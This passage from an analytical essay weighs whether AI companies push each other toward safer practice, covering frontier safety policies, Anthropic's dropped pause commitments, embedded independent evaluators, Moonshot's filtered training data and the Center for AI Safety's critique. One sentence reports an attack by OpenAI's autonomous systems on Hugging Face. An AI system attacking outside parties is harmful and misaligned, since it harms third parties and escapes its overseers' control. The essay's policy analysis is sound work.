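Several developers have also published the principles they want their models to follow. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei explained that Anthropic trains a model on such principles by having one copy respond to a request and another check the response against the list. Anthropic published its list, and OpenAI released a comparable document, the Model Spec, in May 2024. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, but DeepMind had published the rules for its Sparrow assistant in 2022, so Anthropic's list was not the only example available.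 Developers also have little to lose by publishing their principles, since competitors learn almost nothing about how to build a model and customers learn what to expect from one.

A company gives up far more when it holds back a finished product. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. This is weak evidence against a race to the top, because rivals can't copy a decision they may not know about. But it shows that one company's restraint achieves little once a competitor is ready to release something similar.

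### Frontier safety policies

In a frontier safety policy, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will require if a model has them. Anthropic announced plans for such commitments in *Core views on AI safety* and published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. By December 2025, so many developers had such policies that METR was updating a comparison of the policies' common elements.

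Anthropic's example was only one possible cause. METR, then known as ARC Evals, had also promoted such policies. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frontier safety policies. Anthropic probably made it easier for other companies to agree by showing that a company could publish a policy and stay in business.

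A safety policy can be much harder to keep than to publish. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarised Anthropic's original pledge as a promise to stop building its tools if it believed their capabilities had outstripped its ability to control them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. News reports that quoted West and her colleague Heidy Khlaaf linked the change to competition. Khlaaf described it as dropping a "veneer of safety". She thought the policy had been inadequate from the start because it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing chatbots.

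In April 2025, OpenAI had already added a clause to its own policy that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Publishing a policy spread across the industry, but even Anthropic dropped the promise to stop regardless of what rivals do.

The payoff table suggests why. A company that pauses alone could lose its best customers and its place at the frontier, and praise from recruits is unlikely to make up for that. Pausing would also undermine the race to the top, which Amodei believes works best when the company setting the example is in the lead. He has been less consistent about how much leading matters. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that the strategy works only for a company at the frontier. A month later he wrote that it works to some extent for others too.

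### Outside evaluators with staff-like access

The best evidence for a race to the top comes from autumn 2026. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others did. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called the proposal "a great idea" within hours and promised that "we will do the same". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, replied, "Dario is right."

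Anthropic started embedded assessments with METR in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, describes a team of six whose findings the company can't veto. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The practice had spread to Anthropic's main competitor in about two months. Altman had named Amodei's proposal when he promised to copy it, which is unusually direct evidence that one company influenced another.

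Other pressures pushed in the same direction. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman's promise came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

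OpenAI's version is also much narrower than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to agreed subjects. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI responded that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

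Anthropic has also kept a good deal of control. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely gave its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If it would, then publishing even a safety evaluation can have a capabilities externality. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more.

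Giving outsiders this access takes up employees' time, puts secrets at risk and can produce embarrassing findings. OpenAI matched the promise at once but only partly matched the access. One would expect this if outside pressure were strong enough to outweigh some of these drawbacks but not all of them. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but also make clear that it falls short of the pledge.

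OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. OpenAI released figures on its models' pretraining loss in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own the following month. A race to the top doesn't need the same company to lead every time, as long as each feels some pressure to match the other's best practice.

### Moonshot's weaker hacking model

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for safety reasons, even though this lowered the model's hacking scores.

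The loss of hacking ability was real, but it may not have cost Moonshot much business, because most customers don't buy a general assistant to attack computers. Some security companies, though, might want one that can find weaknesses.

Moonshot's decision is hard to attribute to a competitor's example. Anthropic relies partly on safeguards outside the model, but Moonshot publishes its models' parameters, so users can run them without such safeguards. Changing the training is one of the few precautions Moonshot has left. Concern about misuse, its reputation or the authorities could have led it to the same decision without an example from abroad. Chinese models in general have not stayed far behind at hacking, either. In the same month, Anthropic said that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses.

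One such case can't show whether developers will accept larger losses. A better test would be whether a Chinese or American rival follows Moonshot in removing similar material, especially if the rival's customers have been using the ability it removes.

### The dispute over Anthropic's record

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center's director, Hendrycks, co-wrote the safety-capabilities test. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

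Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accompanied the statement. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the Center accuses Anthropic of dropping its commitments to pause, lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it.

The signatories include Geoffrey Irving and Stephen Casper, two researchers who know preference training well. Others signed for very different reasons. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he is unlikely to have signed in support of more pauses. Such a broad coalition shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it is little evidence of which charges are right or whether Anthropic is less safe than its rivals.

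The charge about branding matters most for the race to the top. In the payoff table, outside pressure rewards a company for adopting a costly method. But recruits and customers can usually see only what a company says about its methods. If they reward convincing language as much as real precautions, a company can gain the 5 without giving up the 4, and its rivals will learn to copy the language. Evaluators who can look inside a company and publish what they find would make this harder, so it matters how much access they get.

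A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 said that staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Fortune, 2026). Amodei rejects this description of the strategy, writing that a race to the top does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. The two ideas are also in tension, because if Anthropic's example reliably improves its rivals, it matters less who gets there first.

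### Anthropic's replies

Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that Anthropic was not engaging with the main objections to an AI safety bill it had drafted. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He also conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

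One of the nine was the delayed release of the Mythos models. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence. Amodei estimated that the delay used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This was a substantial sacrifice, and Anthropic made it after dropping its formal commitments to pause. The company was evidently still willing to wait in some cases, though outsiders could no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

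Another example on the list supports the critics more than it supports Amodei. He said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. In the payoff table, this is the case where only A adopts the costly method, which puts Anthropic at a disadvantage and lets a competitor gain by not copying it.

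The nine decisions are good evidence that Anthropic has sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, although the estimates of what it gave up are Amodei's own. They are weaker evidence for a race to the top, which depends on how other companies responded. Some support for that comes from an outside critic, CA23, who calls Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed" in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) but grants that Anthropic has probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. CA23 also expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month, which would leave little time for demanding precautions at the most dangerous stage.

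Amodei acknowledges the strategy's main drawback. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies this tradeoff. Judging whether he is right would require estimating how much safer Anthropic made other companies and how much it sped them up. The estimates of ChatGPT's effect on AI timelines show how uncertain even the figure for speed would be.

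### Rules in place of examples

Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But he wants the whole industry to slow down, and in November he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these rules voluntarily.

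A law directly changes the incentive to adopt costly methods. In the payoff table, a fine of more than 4 for failing to adopt would make adoption worthwhile whatever the rival did, even if no recruit or customer noticed. Anyone who asks for such a law tacitly admits that example and reputation are not enough by themselves.

Some critics don't want Anthropic to write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning. Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, objected instead to Anthropic's lobbying for more regulation. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it called this an attempt at "regulatory capture against open source" and said it was not a race to the top. Altman and Musk welcomed the proposal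 to slow down, but President Trump rejected it within days, saying it would help China.

Voluntary examples can still make a law easier to pass by showing that a requirement is workable. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frontier safety policies, became law in September 2025, two years after Anthropic voluntarily published its own. Anthropic supported the bill, and Amodei counts it among the company's contributions.
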